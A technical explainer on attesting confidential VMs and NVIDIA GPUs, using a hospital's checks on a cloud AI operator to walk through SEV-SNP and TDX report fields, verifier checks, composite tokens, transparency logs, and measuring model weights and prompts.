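The current version describes the firmware running now. The committed version matters because a hypervisor can install new firmware on trial and later return to the committed one, even while VMs are running. A verifier that checks only the current version could approve a machine that goes back to vulnerable firmware an hour later. The launch version describes the firmware that was in place when the VM started and that took the launch measurement. The reported version determines the signing key. After an update, the operator may keep the reported version at an older value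 to give customers time to fetch the new certificates. A fully patched machine can therefore look outdated, but the firmware never lets the reported version exceed the installed one.

Intel instead publishes a rating table for each type of platform, with the newest level first. In the documentation of its certification service, Intel specifies how the verifier compares a machine with this table. The verifier takes 16 component versions and the version of the certification enclave from the PCK certificate, and up to 16 more numbers from the quote. It goes down the table to the first level at which all of the machine's numbers are at least as high as required, and reads off the status.

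Intel's sample table has two levels, which differ only in the minimum version of the certification enclave they require. If everything else matches, a platform with version 11 or higher is "UpToDate", and one with versions 5 to 10 is "OutOfDate". A platform with version 4 matches neither level and is therefore unsupported.

Five statuses fall between "UpToDate" and "Revoked". "ConfigurationNeeded" means that the firmware is current but the operator may have to change a setting. "SWHardeningNeeded" means that the software inside the protected environment may need its own defences. A third status combines these two. The remaining two are "OutOfDate" and a variant of it for machines that may also need a settings change. Newer TDX modules and the Quoting Enclave each get a rating separate from the platform's, and a cautious verifier goes by the worst of the three.

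### Why an old report fails

The nonce prevents replay because the guest puts it into the guest-data field, which the signature covers. An operator that has saved a report from the approved software can't write a new nonce into it without invalidating the signature. The operator could request a fresh report from a doctored VM, but that report would contain the doctored VM's measurement.

The operator can't insert the new nonce into a request on its way to the hardware either. On AMD, the guest and the security processor number their messages and encrypt them with keys that the hypervisor doesn't have. The hypervisor carries these messages but can't read them, and it can't alter or replay them undetected. AMD has also added a command that lets the host itself request a report about a guest. The firmware fills the guest-data field of such a report with zeros and marks the request as coming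 from the host, so the operator can't present the report as an answer to a nonce.

The nonce has to be long enough that the operator can't usefully stockpile answers to replay later. An honest VM signs any challenge it receives, so the operator can send it challenges of its own and save the responses. A 4-byte nonce has about 4.3 billion possible values, and one AMD report for each would fit into roughly 5 terabytes. A random 32-byte nonce has 2^256 possible values, too many for any stockpile to make a noticeable difference. The verifier also has to choose the nonce itself and use it only once.

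Even a correct nonce doesn't show that the report comes from the machine at the other end of the connection, because the operator could forward the challenge to an honest VM elsewhere. To rule that out, the guest has to put the connection's key into the same field as the nonce.

### What a virtual TPM adds

A virtual TPM (vTPM) is a program that imitates a TPM chip for a VM. It keeps registers that work like Intel's RTMRs and signs their contents on request. It is most useful on AMD, whose hardware report has no registers for anything that starts after launch. Many existing tools can read a TPM's records, which saves customers some work.

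According to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*, Google's vTPM covers the bootloader and the kernel, while the reports signed by AMD's or Intel's hardware cover the hardware and firmware environment. Google manages the vTPM, so the hospital has to trust Google's software to record the start-up accurately and protect the signing key. A dishonest operator could have its vTPM sign a record of a clean start-up that never took place.

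Google's own verifier can also check vTPM evidence, but only for VMs that use AMD's older SEV technology. Google recommends this option "if your trust model allows it". The hospital's trust model doesn't allow it, because Google would be supplying both the machine and the evidence, and then checking that evidence itself.

A better arrangement is to run the vTPM inside the VM's encrypted memory. SEV-SNP divides a VM into four privilege levels, and a vTPM at level 0, the most privileged, is protected from both the host and the guest's own kernel. The launch measurement covers the vTPM's code, and the vTPM puts a hash of its public key into REPORT_DATA, so the hardware's signature authenticates the key. The verifier should also check that the report gives the privilege level as 0. Less privileged software can request reports too, and could include the hash of a fake vTPM's key, but the firmware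 won't let it claim a more privileged level than its own. If the operator wrote the vTPM, the hospital still has to trust or inspect that code, but the operator can no longer replace it unnoticed.

### The checks in order

The verifier should refuse the machine if any one of these checks fails.

1. Read the format version and the processor generation, and parse the fields accordingly. Layouts change: NewReleases' *github google/go-sev-guest v0.14.0*, a copy of the release notes for a Google library, lists new fields from revision 1.58 of AMD's specification. A verifier that reads the wrong bytes may credit a machine with firmware it doesn't have.
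2. Follow the certificates up to a root obtained from the manufacturer beforehand. If the verifier accepts whatever root arrives with the evidence, an attacker can invent a manufacturer and sign anything.
3. Check expiry dates and revocation lists for the whole chain. Without this, a stolen key keeps working after the manufacturer has withdrawn it.
4. Verify the signature, and refuse evidence that has none. Otherwise the attacker can edit every field in transit. AMD's hypervisor can switch signing off, in which case the firmware writes zeros where the signature should be.
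5. Check that the signing key fits the claims. On AMD, compare the version numbers in the VCEK certificate with the reported version, and the chip ID too, unless the operator has masked it. An attacker who has taken over old firmware can write any version number into a report but can't derive the newer key. On Intel, compare the Quoting Enclave's signer, product number and attributes with Intel's description. Otherwise an operator might get an enclave of its own certified and sign invented quotes with it.
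6. Compare the guest-data field with the nonce. If the verifier skips this, an old report from an honest machine will do.
7. Confirm that debug mode is off, and look at the rest of the policy. With debugging on, the host can read the notes and the weights. AMD's policy can also allow a migration agent, a second VM that manages moves to other machines. The agent belongs to the trusted computing base, so the verifier should refuse one that it doesn't know.
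8. Compare the firmware versions with the required minimum. Below it, an attacker can use a published flaw, and possibly falsify the remaining fields as well.
9. Compare the launch measurement with the reference value, which the hospital has to obtain separately. Without this comparison, the operator can run any program it likes on genuine, fully patched hardware.
10. Recompute the runtime registers or the vTPM's record from the event log, and compare the logged components with their reference values. If nobody does this, approved firmware can go on to start a doctored kernel.

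### Three reports

The hospital's verifier requests evidence from three AMD Genoa machines and sends each a different nonce. All values below are invented, and the hashes and nonces are shortened. The version rows show the reported version, and everything not listed is correct.

| Field | Required | Report A | Report B | Report C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature and certificates | Valid | Valid | Valid | Valid |
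| REPORT_DATA | The nonce sent | 5d07…a1, matches | 90be…37, matches | c31f…e8, matches |
| MEASUREMENT | 7b2e…c4 | 7b2e…c4 | 7b2e…c4 | 7b2e…c4 |
| POLICY | Bit 19 is 0 | 0x30000 | 0xB0000 | 0x30000 |
| SEV-SNP firmware | 21 or higher | 23 | 23 | 14 |
| Microcode | 72 or higher | 72 | 72 | 84 |
| Result | | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |

Report A passes, and the hospital can go on to check the GPU.

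Report B comes from a genuine, well-patched chip running the approved software. Its measurement matches A's because the hash covers what the host loaded, not the policy under which the VM runs. To check whether debugging is on, the verifier takes the bitwise AND of the policy and 0x80000, the value of bit 19. This keeps only the bits that are set in both numbers. The result is zero for A and 0x80000 for B, so debugging is on for B and the host can decrypt that VM's memory at any time.

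Report C fails only because its SEV-SNP firmware is at version 14 and the minimum is 21. Its measurement matches, but the outdated firmware took that measurement, so the match can't be relied on. Its newer microcode doesn't make up for the old firmware. AMD packs the version numbers into a single 64-bit field, with the microcode in the highest byte and, on this generation, the SEV-SNP firmware in the next. C's field begins 0x540E and the minimum begins 0x4815, so a program that compares them as whole numbers would wrongly conclude that C meets the minimum. The verifier has to compare the components one at a time.

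On Intel machines, B's fault would show up as a nonzero debug bit in the TD attributes, and C's as a status such as "OutOfDate".

### Common mistakes

The worst mistake is to check only the signature, because anyone who rents a confidential VM can have the hardware sign a report on any program. If the verifier doesn't also check the measurement, an operator can read the notes without forging anything, by running its own software in a confidential VM.

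A verifier that accepts every outdated status can let in platforms that are years out of date, because "OutOfDate" can apply to any level down to the lowest in Intel's table. In the sample table, it applies to a level dated January 2018. But operators take time to install updates, and a strict verifier may cut the hospital off in the meantime. Intel can attach the numbers of the relevant security advisories to each level. A hospital that needs some leeway can read those advisories, accept the ones that don't affect it, and set a date on which the exception ends.

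A processor rated "UpToDate" can still have known flaws. By default, Intel's service returns its "standard" rating table, which commonly reflects a flaw only 12 months after disclosure. The "early" table usually does so on the day of disclosure, but the verifier has to request it.

Some verifiers also rely too heavily on fields that the operator filled in. AMD's report has a HOST_DATA field, which the hypervisor can set to any value at launch. The signature confirms only that the hypervisor supplied this value, not that the value is true. The family and image IDs come from an optional identity block that the hypervisor also passes in at launch. The customer can sign this block in advance, together with the measurement it expects, and the firmware then refuses to complete the launch if the two measurements differ. But an operator can also sign a block of its own, so the verifier can rely on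 the IDs only if it checks that the signing-key hash in the report matches the hash of the customer's key.

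## Checking the GPU and joining the two proofs

A confidential VM can pass every check on its processor while the GPU attached to it runs in normal mode, which lets the host read the GPU's memory. The hospital therefore also needs evidence from the GPU, and a reason to believe that this GPU is the one that will process its notes.

### How a GPU enters confidential mode

NVIDIA documents its design only in outline and keeps most of the firmware closed. Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University reconstructed much of the rest in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025, presented at MLSys 2026). They logged what NVIDIA's open-source drivers sent to an H100, intercepted the encryption calls made by NVIDIA's closed-source libraries, and compared the results with the company's patents. By their account, the GPU starts up roughly as follows.

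1. The GPU reads its mode setting from a small memory chip attached to it. A change to the setting takes effect only after the next reset.
2. Several security processors inside the GPU start one after another, and each runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The driver in the confidential VM supplies some of this firmware, and the GPU checks the signature before running it.
3. The GPU mixes its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key. It certifies that key with the Device Identity Key, the key that NVIDIA burns into each GPU at manufacture.
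4. The driver and the GPU open a session under SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry protocol with which devices identify themselves and agree on keys. From one shared secret they derive 44 session keys, each for one purpose and mostly for one direction of traffic.
5. The GPU closes off most of its memory as the Compute Protected Region, which the host can't access. A computing unit that has used this region can't access memory outside it, so it can't copy the notes to a place where the host could read them.
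6. Software in the VM attests the GPU and then sets it to "ready", after which it accepts work.

Asad and Grunseid describe the last steps differently, saying that the GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds. In Gu and colleagues' account, the driver and the GPU agree on the keys during start-up, and only the "ready" setting keeps work from running on the GPU. Software in the VM controls that setting, so a carelessly built VM image could mark the GPU ready without checking it. The hospital therefore has to use the processor's evidence to confirm which software is running in the VM.

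To test the firewall around the GPU, Gu and colleagues acted as a hostile host and read the 16 MB address range of its control registers, four bytes at a time. In normal mode, 7.94% of the reads returned values. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, and 1,042 locations still returned values. NVIDIA publishes no description of these registers, so the team could not tell whether leaving them readable is safe.

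Data crosses between the VM and the GPU through the bounce buffer, which Gu and colleagues call a staging buffer. Each channel keeps a counter that advances with every message, so the GPU rejects old messages the host replays. But the encryption covers only part of the buffer. The team could read the headers and queue positions of the driver's commands, though not the commands themselves. A hostile host might be able to make the GPU repeat or skip commands by altering the queue positions. The signals confirming that GPU memory has been wiped were also unprotected. The team reported its findings to NVIDIA.

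The hospital's notes and the model's weights would mostly travel through CUDA, NVIDIA's closed-source programming layer. The team could see which session keys CUDA fetched but not how it used them, so they rated the security of this path as unknown and called their description of it speculation. They also had to infer how the chip's internal processors divide their work. An NVIDIA talk describes one processor as handling attestation, while the company's patents describe another. A customer can accept that uncertainty because both processors belong to the trusted computing base. The uncertainty about CUDA is more serious because it concerns the notes and weights that the system is meant to protect.

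Sources disagree about whether the GPU encrypts its own memory. According to Gu and colleagues, code and data have to be in plain text in GPU memory while the GPU works on them, and the firewall keeps the host out. *C8s* (2026), a design for confidential clusters that run containers, describes memory encryption instead. Yin and Wang agree with Gu and colleagues about the firewall but cite them for it, so this isn't independent confirmation. Nobody in these studies probed the memory chips, and Gu and colleagues treat such probing as outside the threat model.

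### What the verifier checks

The GPU's attestation report comes with a chain of five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the driver, including NVIDIA's root. As with the processor, the verifier uses its own copy of the root instead of the supplied one. It then checks NVIDIA's online status service for revoked certificates in the chain and verifies the report's signature.

The report contains 64 measurement records, each with the hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration. It also identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the GPU's built-in start-up firmware. NVIDIA publishes the permitted values in signed files called reference integrity manifests. The verifier downloads the manifests for the two reported versions, checks their signatures and certificates, and compares the measurements with the permitted values. The GPU fails attestation if any measurement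 doesn't match.

The verifier chooses which manifests to download based on the GPU's own report, so a match shows that the firmware is a genuine NVIDIA release but not that it is recent. A hospital that wants a minimum version has to require it in its policy. The documentation for Intel's verification service, Intel Trust Authority, includes sample policies that accept only one driver version and one VBIOS version (Intel, 2026).

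The "driver" manifest is easy to misread. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), an evaluation of confidential GPUs on Google Cloud by the security firm CENSUS, points out that the GPU measures the firmware that the driver loads into it, not the driver program itself. The driver runs in the VM, where a tampered version could interfere with the SPDM session and its keys. The hospital can detect tampering only through the processor's evidence, and only if its measurements cover the VM's file system as well as its kernel.

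NVIDIA's attestation doesn't establish where the GPU is either, which matters to a hospital whose contract requires the data to stay in one country. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, estimate location from network delays and recognise individual chips by small differences in memory timing. They developed the method for rented GPUs that offer customers no attestation. The method placed one B200 within 44 km of its stated data centre. It can't check firmware or keep data secret, so it could only supplement NVIDIA's proof.

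### Checking locally or through NVIDIA

The hospital can run the GPU checks itself or send the evidence to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which returns a signed token with the results. NVIDIA supplies software kits for the checks, along with the manifest and certificate status services.

Intel's service can check GPU evidence with a local verifier, but it still downloads the manifests and certificate statuses from NVIDIA. The local verifier mainly makes the check less dependent on NRAS being available at that moment. When Intel's service uses NRAS, it issues no token during an NRAS outage, and the nonce can expire during a long delay. Local checking also lets the hospital see each comparison for itself, while an NRAS customer relies on NVIDIA's result.

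Remote checking takes less work. Red Hat offers a build of Trustee, an open-source attestation and key-release service, that sends GPU evidence to NRAS in its strict configuration. The administrator has to supply reference values for the processor but not for the GPU. However, this means the default setup doesn't include the customer's own rules about which GPU firmware is acceptable.

### Why two valid proofs may describe two machines

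Using the same nonce for the processor quote and the GPU report shows that both are recent, but not that the two chips are connected. Suppose the hospital collects the two proofs separately. The operator runs the approved software in a confidential VM on one server but attaches an unprotected GPU, then forwards the GPU challenge to a correctly configured GPU in a different server. Both signatures are valid and both nonces match, but the notes will go to the unprotected GPU unless the software in the VM refuses to use it.

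The software in the VM can make that connection because it sets up the encrypted session with the GPU. If it attests the GPU at the other end of that session and refuses to use any other, the hospital can rely on it to join the two proofs. The processor's evidence must then show that the VM is running this software. Intel accordingly describes the GPU's trust model as dependent on the processor's TEE, and warns that attesting the GPU alone isn't a complete solution. Because of this dependence, an attacker with a stolen processor key could fake the VM's proof and use a genuine GPU to produce the other.

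The VM could also put a hash of the GPU's evidence into the guest-data field of the processor's evidence, so that the processor signs the hash. This would stop the operator from swapping the GPU's evidence afterwards. But it would show only that the VM received that evidence, not that the VM sends its data to that GPU, so the hospital would still depend on the software to do that.

### Composite tokens

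Composite attestation covers the VM and its GPUs in one appraisal. In Intel's version, a client program in the VM collects a TDX quote and evidence from up to eight GPUs. Intel Trust Authority checks the quote and forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's attestation service, NRAS. Intel Trust Authority then verifies the certificate behind the NRAS response and embeds that response in its own signed token, which lists an overall GPU result and details for each GPU.

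The token puts two results into one document, but Intel's sample contains no claim that the GPUs are attached to the VM, and Intel's architecture description allows the GPU to be "local or remote". A relying party that wants the VM and GPU to be on the same machine still has to know that the software in the VM checks the GPU it uses.

*EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) addresses this more directly. The proposal, by engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, defines a common format for the results of different verifiers and is written for Microsoft's Azure cloud. One claim in the format indicates whether all the components are "provably bound to each other" and can be true, false or unknown.

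| | Intel's composite token | Kostal and colleagues' draft |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In use | Individual proposal at the IETF |
| Components with separate results | The TDX VM and each GPU | The TDX platform, the guest's start-up and each GPU |
| Claim that they belong together | None in the sample | Yes, but optional |
| If one GPU fails | Overall GPU result is false; the customer's policy decides | The relying party should release nothing |
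| GPUs added later | Not covered by the existing token | Forbidden without a new attestation |

The draft identifies the right property but doesn't prescribe a test for it, so the meaning of "true" depends on how the verifier established it. The draft also has no formal standing at the IETF. The version of 21 May 2026 was due to expire on 22 November unless renewed.

The hospital has to read the details in either format. In Intel's sample token, every GPU passes while the processor's firmware status is "OutOfDate". The draft's sample has the same outdated status but an overall verdict of "affirming", the format's term for a positive result. The GPU's verdict is also "affirming", although the verifier found no reference values for measurements of the chip's fuses and some of its firmware. These samples are only illustrations, but software that checks only the top-level verdict would accept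 real machines in the same state.

A customer can use Trustee to release a secret only after checking both the processor and the GPU. Trustee produces a separate result for each and, by default, requires every category in both to be affirming. *C8s* similarly puts the GPU's evidence into a combined report for each machine and checks it alongside the processor's measurement.

### Joining the proofs by hand on Google Cloud

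CENSUS tested early-access machines with Intel TDX and H100 GPUs for its April 2025 evaluation. Intel's composite attestation did not work on Google Cloud at the time, so the firm wrote its own client and server to join the proofs.

The client sent a nonce to the server program in the VM. The program created a new key pair and a certificate, then requested a TDX quote whose guest-data field contained the nonce and a hash of the certificate. After checking the quote, the client opened an encrypted connection and confirmed that the server used the same certificate. The server program then checked that the GPU was ready, in confidential mode and not in developer mode. It obtained a token for the GPU through NVIDIA's service and returned it over the same connection.

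This ties the GPU token to the attested VM, provided that the approved program queries its own GPU. One weakness in the design is that the program, rather than the client, chose the GPU nonce, so the client also had to trust the program for the freshness of that proof. A client could avoid this by supplying a second nonce.

The basic attestation worked, and CENSUS counted the same 44 session keys as Gu and colleagues. The firm also rebuilt Intel's Quoting Enclave from source and got a measurement that matched Intel's. It found several gaps elsewhere.

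- Intel offered no way to rebuild the TDX module, and Google did not publish the source of its virtual firmware. A customer could compare both measurements with the companies' values but couldn't connect them to code that anyone outside had inspected.
- According to CENSUS, Intel can derive the private keys that certify its machines' attestation keys. It could therefore sign an altered quote without breaking the certificate chain. CENSUS considers this unlikely.
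- A customer who accepts Intel's token without comparing it with the original quote moves the root of trust from the hardware to Intel's online service. CENSUS found a bug in that service during its tests and reported it to Intel, so this is more than a theoretical concern.
- The GPU's report did not show whether the GPU was in the ready state, although the GPU refused to run work until software in the VM had set it.
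- CENSUS could not divide the H100 among several tenants with NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature, and it did not find out why.

A driver newer than the one in NVIDIA's deployment guide crashed the VM's kernel. The hospital wants security updates promptly, but it may therefore have to wait until NVIDIA supports a particular combination of versions.

Google or Intel may have fixed some of these problems since. According to its June 2026 documentation, Intel supports GPU attestation on "certain" clouds, but the documentation doesn't name them, so a Google Cloud customer should test the composite method before building on it.

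### Models that need several GPUs

When a model is too large for one GPU, it runs on several that exchange data over NVLink connections and the switches between them. Under Protected PCIe, NVIDIA's solution for Hopper machines, the operator assigns the whole connected group of GPUs to one tenant, so no other tenant shares the switches. Someone who can tap the connections can still read the data, because Hopper leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted for speed. A customer who needs only two GPUs must also take the entire group.

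Blackwell machines, which do encrypt this traffic, let the operator divide the switch fabric among tenants. On the eight-GPU B300 server that Yin and Wang tested, the options were one group of eight, two groups of four, four groups of two, or eight single GPUs. A program on the host called Fabric Manager sets up a partition before the tenant's VM starts, which takes 10 to 20 seconds.

Yin and Wang ran two confidential VMs at the same time, each with two GPUs, and each VM could see only its own GPUs. Two VMs with four GPUs each also started with working attestation and encryption. A bug in the host's fabric software kept them from fully testing the group of eight GPUs. These results are encouraging for normal operation, but all the tests used an honest Fabric Manager.

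The tenant can verify the TDX quote, the GPU reports and the GPUs' confidential mode, and can see the state of the fabric from inside its VM. It can't verify which Fabric Manager program the host runs, how the operator configured it, or what routing tables it loaded into the switches. These tables determine where NVLink traffic can go. Encryption should prevent a dishonest operator from reading misdirected traffic, but Yin and Wang did not test that case. They suggest moving Fabric Manager into a VM that tenants can attest, and signing the routing state.

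The composite formats don't close this gap. Kostal and colleagues assume that GPUs do not share confidential data over NVLink, which rules out splitting a model across several GPUs. Red Hat's OpenShift sandboxed containers, which run pods in confidential VMs and use Trustee for attestation, could attach only one confidential GPU to a pod as of May 2026. Intel's token can list eight GPUs, but Intel's June 2026 samples contain no claims about the switches or Fabric Manager. If the model company's model fits on one GPU, the hospital can avoid this problem by requiring a single-GPU machine.

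### Direct links between the VM and the GPU

TDISP, the standard that would let a GPU access a VM's private memory directly, would also change how the two proofs fit together. According to Gu and colleagues, the host starts the process when it assigns the GPU to the VM. A trusted component on the processor's side checks the GPU's identity and measurements, then passes the evidence to the VM, which makes the final decision. If the VM accepts the GPU, the processor gives the GPU access to the VM's memory and continues to enforce which memory the GPU may use.

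The processor's own protections would then help connect the VM to a particular GPU, a task that the driver and other software in the VM now perform. Programmers would no longer have to decide which data to encrypt before it enters the staging buffer, so they would be less likely to leave some exposed. But the GPU would gain direct access to the VM's memory, so a flaw in the GPU could expose more than the data sent to it.

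Intel and AMD have defined their hardware parts, called TDX Connect and SEV-TIO respectively, but the software is unfinished. Gu and colleagues report from NVIDIA's release notes that driver version 590 still supported only staging buffers on Hopper and Blackwell. Linux 6.19 added the first support for link encryption and device authentication in February 2026, and more is planned for later versions. Kostal and colleagues' draft already includes a claim that distinguishes a GPU attested for TDISP from one attested for a bounce buffer, so a relying party can refuse a result meant for the other mode.

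## Establishing which software and which model are running

All three AMD reports in the earlier example had the launch measurement 7b2e…c4, which matched the hospital's reference value. To find out what the software does with its notes, the hospital also has to connect this hash to code that someone it trusts has examined.

### From a hash to known code

A reproducible build makes this connection through the source code, which a compiler turns into the binary file that a machine runs. Two people who compile the same source usually get slightly different files, because build tools insert things like dates and folder names. Developers can remove these differences by fixing the tool versions and everything else that affects the output. Anyone can then rebuild the VM image and compare hashes. If the hospital's own build has the hash 7b2e…c4, the hospital knows that the software came from that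 source without having to trust the company that built it. Someone still has to read the source, and a compromised compiler could insert the same back door into everyone's copy.

When code stays secret, an auditor can examine the source and sign a statement naming the resulting hash. The hospital then relies on the auditor's skill and honesty, and on how much the auditor had time to examine. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes a review by the security firm Trail of Bits, in which six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on Meta's system and found 28 problems. They did not test physical attacks or review AMD's and NVIDIA's firmware, and Meta was still developing the system at the time. Meta now releases a new base image for its VMs every week, so a statement about one hash soon goes out of date. The Trusted Computing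 Group suggests that all of a vendor's customers rely on a single audit to spread the cost, but with weekly releases someone would also have to review every change.

A transparency log is a public list of hashes. Its operator can add entries, but nobody can remove one unnoticed. The customer's software rejects any machine whose measurement is not in the log. To run a doctored build, even for a single customer, a company therefore has to publish the build's hash in the log.

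Many such logs use a Merkle tree. The log operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash remains. This hash, called the root, depends on every entry. To prove that an entry is present, the operator supplies one neighbouring hash per level, which is 20 hashes for a million entries because 2^20 is about a million. A similar proof shows that today's list only adds to yesterday's. The operator could still show the hospital one tree and everyone else another, so customers and outside observers have to compare roots.

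| Method | What it establishes | What the hospital still trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible build | The binary comes from this source code | Whoever reads the source, and the build tools |
| Audit of a named build | An expert examined the code behind this hash | The auditor, including the choice of what to leave out |
| Transparency log | The company listed this hash in public | Whoever runs and watches the log, and whoever examines the binaries |

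According to the Trusted Computing Group, a log doesn't guarantee that anyone inspected the listed software, and hashes alone would not help customers if a state forced the operator to deploy a compromised build. Researchers need the binary behind each hash, and preferably the source.

### Three designs in use

Apple, Google and Meta run AI models for phone users on servers that the users can't inspect. Their designs differ in who checks the servers and what outsiders can examine.

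Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 on servers with its own chips. Its central promise, quoted by Willison (2024), is that a user's device sends data only to servers that attest to running software listed in a public log. Apple promised to publish the image of every production release, including the operating system and the applications. According to a copy of the announcement on ComputerBase, Apple publishes each image within 90 days of its log entry, or once the relevant software updates are available if that is sooner. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers check the log's consistency, download the binaries and start a release on a Mac. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the servers must also be unable to widen privileged access while running, such as by loading additional software, since a listed program could otherwise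 load an unlisted one.

Researchers receive binaries, so they have to work out from machine code what each program does. The delay also means a malicious build could run for up to three months before outsiders saw more than its hash. The log would let outsiders discover such a build afterwards but would not prevent it from running.

In 2026, Apple extended the service to Google Cloud, using Intel TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. This resembles the hospital's arrangement, since one company's software runs on another's machines. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that the company's devices trust only software it has approved, and that it keeps an append-only ledger of the Google hardware it uses. Attestation of any component that could leak user data must rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. Apple also includes the host's software in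 the trusted computing base and applies the same publication rules to it, because it does not rely on confidential computing alone to stop side channels. At the announcement, Apple planned to phase in the full protections over a summer preview period and publish an updated security guide later in the year.

Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models on its own TPU chips, behind front-end servers in AMD confidential VMs. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), internal services compare each server with internal reference values and give it access to a secret key only if it matches. A phone accepts any server that can use this key. Google publishes the hashes of the application binaries in a ledger before the binaries serve traffic, but the phone relies on Google to check them.

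NCC Group, a security firm, reviewed the design for Google. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) report in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* that only Google and auditors it admits to its internal systems can verify the components. The reviewers could not readily tell whether some binaries depend on configuration packages that the log does not track. The instructions for auditors also gave no way to validate the keys used to sign log entries, so an auditor who followed them would accept an attacker's key.

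Anderson and colleagues conclude that the design protects users well against a rogue employee, but that Google as an organisation could bypass it. Borg Prime, the system that schedules all of Google's internal jobs, could issue a fraudulent token to a modified front-end server, which would copy user data elsewhere. The reviewers call this power unavoidable, since Google also designs the TPUs and could build a leak into them. But building a leak into a chip is much more work than issuing a token. If phones compared the AMD evidence with a public log themselves, Google could no longer issue a fraudulent token without leaving a trace. In November 2025, Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in a future release.

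Meta's Private Processing summarises WhatsApp messages on AMD processors and NVIDIA H100s. According to the October 2026 version of Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), the WhatsApp app checks the AMD evidence itself and requires the measurements to be signed by Cloudflare, an outside company that keeps the log. The log is a simple list, not a Merkle tree. If Cloudflare signed a hash but left it off the list, the app would accept it and researchers who read only the list would not know. Hess and colleagues therefore noted that the system relies on one central party being honest.

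Eligible researchers can obtain Meta's binaries, but the models and system prompts stay private, and only their hashes go into the log. Each type of file has its own section of the log, called a namespace, but at the time of the review nothing enforced this separation. An insider could perhaps have listed a doctored VM image as a private file, which Meta would never have had to release. Meta has fixed this, and the app now requires the expected namespace.

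Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) also rates outsiders' inability to reproduce the VM images as a high-severity problem. Hess and colleagues advised Meta to publish source code wherever possible, work towards reproducible builds and commit to a maximum delay before releasing each image. By May 2025, Meta had fully resolved six of the eight high-severity findings, including one about stale attestation on new connections, and partly resolved the other two. A low-severity problem, in which the log check for private files could fail silently, was still open. heise online's *Writing Help* reports that Trail of Bits and NCC Group, which both reviewed Meta's system, found that its security ultimately depends on assumptions of trust.

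| | Apple | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the server's software | The user's device | Google's internal services | The WhatsApp app |
| What outsiders can examine | Binaries of every production release | Hashes; code only for auditors whom Google admits | Binaries, for eligible researchers |
| Log | Append-only, with consistency checks | Ledger of hashes | List that Cloudflare keeps and signs |
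| Latest documented state | Google Cloud version in a phased preview, 2026 | Outside inspection of evidence planned, November 2025 | Updated design, October 2026 |

Apple's design gives outsiders the most material for checking what is running, and Google's gives the least. None of the three companies promises that the public can rebuild all of its software from source.

### Measuring the model

Model weights can fill tens or hundreds of gigabytes, so the system usually loads them from disk after the launch measurement. Software that the processor has already measured must therefore hash the weights and bind the hash to the signed evidence.

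One way to verify which model is running is to include the expected hash of its weights in the measured software. Meta does this for the VM's main file system. The launch measurement covers the firmware, the kernel, the kernel's command line and a small start-up file system called the initrd. The initrd contains the expected hash of the main file system and checks the file system against it before start-up continues. A model company could add the hash of its weights to this chain. Start-up would then stop if the weights had been altered, and changing the expected hash to match them would change the launch measurement. The drawback is that every new model needs a new VM image and a new reference value.

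The measured software can instead hash whatever weights it receives and report the hash. On Intel machines, it can extend a runtime register such as RTMR3 with the hash. AMD's reports have no such register, so Meta's software lists the hashes of the loaded files in a bundle and puts a hash of that bundle into the guest-data field. This lets the company change the model without rebuilding the VM, but the verifier must also compare the reported model hash with a reference value, because the launch measurement alone would pass with any model.

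The host controls the disk, so it could supply the genuine weights when the program hashes them and different ones when the program reads them again to load them. To prevent this, the program should copy the weights into protected memory, then hash and load that copy.

A model is a folder of files, and combining them carelessly before hashing can give two different folders the same hash. Anderson and colleagues found this ambiguity in Google's log, where a procedure joined three text fields with spaces before hashing them. The fields "david", "alice bob" and "charlie" produced the same hash as "david", "alice" and "bob charlie". The practical impact appeared minimal. Hess and colleagues reported a related flaw in Meta's system, whose hashes of private files did not preserve the file structure. Meta fixed it. A safer method is to write a manifest that lists each file's name, length and hash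 in a fixed format, and to use the manifest's hash as the model's identity.

The manifest has to include more than the weights, because other files also determine the answers:

- The tokenizer converts text into the numbers that the model processes. A doctored one could drop the word "not" from a patient note while the hash of the weights still matched.
- The system prompt is the standing instruction that precedes each request. A changed prompt could tell the model to leave allergies out of its summaries.
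- Serving settings control matters such as the length of answers and what the server stores. Meta, for instance, turns off a cache that would otherwise keep data from one request after it had finished.
- An adapter changes the model's behaviour without changing the base weights, so it needs a hash of its own.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model acts through other software. Omega treats models, adapters, prompts and tools as untrusted until it has measured them and added them to one attested identity. It reuses earlier measurements of the underlying platform and creates new ones only for the parts that change.

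If nobody measures the weights, the operator can secretly replace the model with a smaller one that costs less to run, or with one trained to give bad advice. The risk is greater with file formats that can run commands when opened, such as Python's pickle format, which Hess and colleagues found Meta's servers used to store and load models. If a pickle file is unmeasured, someone who can replace the model can also run code inside the TEE, alongside the decrypted notes.

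### Attesting facts about a model

*PAL*M* connects a model's hash to facts that the hash alone doesn't show, such as a test score or the model's training data. The system uses Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100.

1. Someone requests an operation, such as an evaluation, and supplies a challenge and the inputs, or names inputs that the model's owner already has.
2. A measured program in the confidential VM loads the inputs and hashes them.
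3. The program runs the operation, with the GPU if necessary, and hashes the outputs.
4. It ties the operation, the challenge, the hashes and the GPU's attestation token to the processor's quote.

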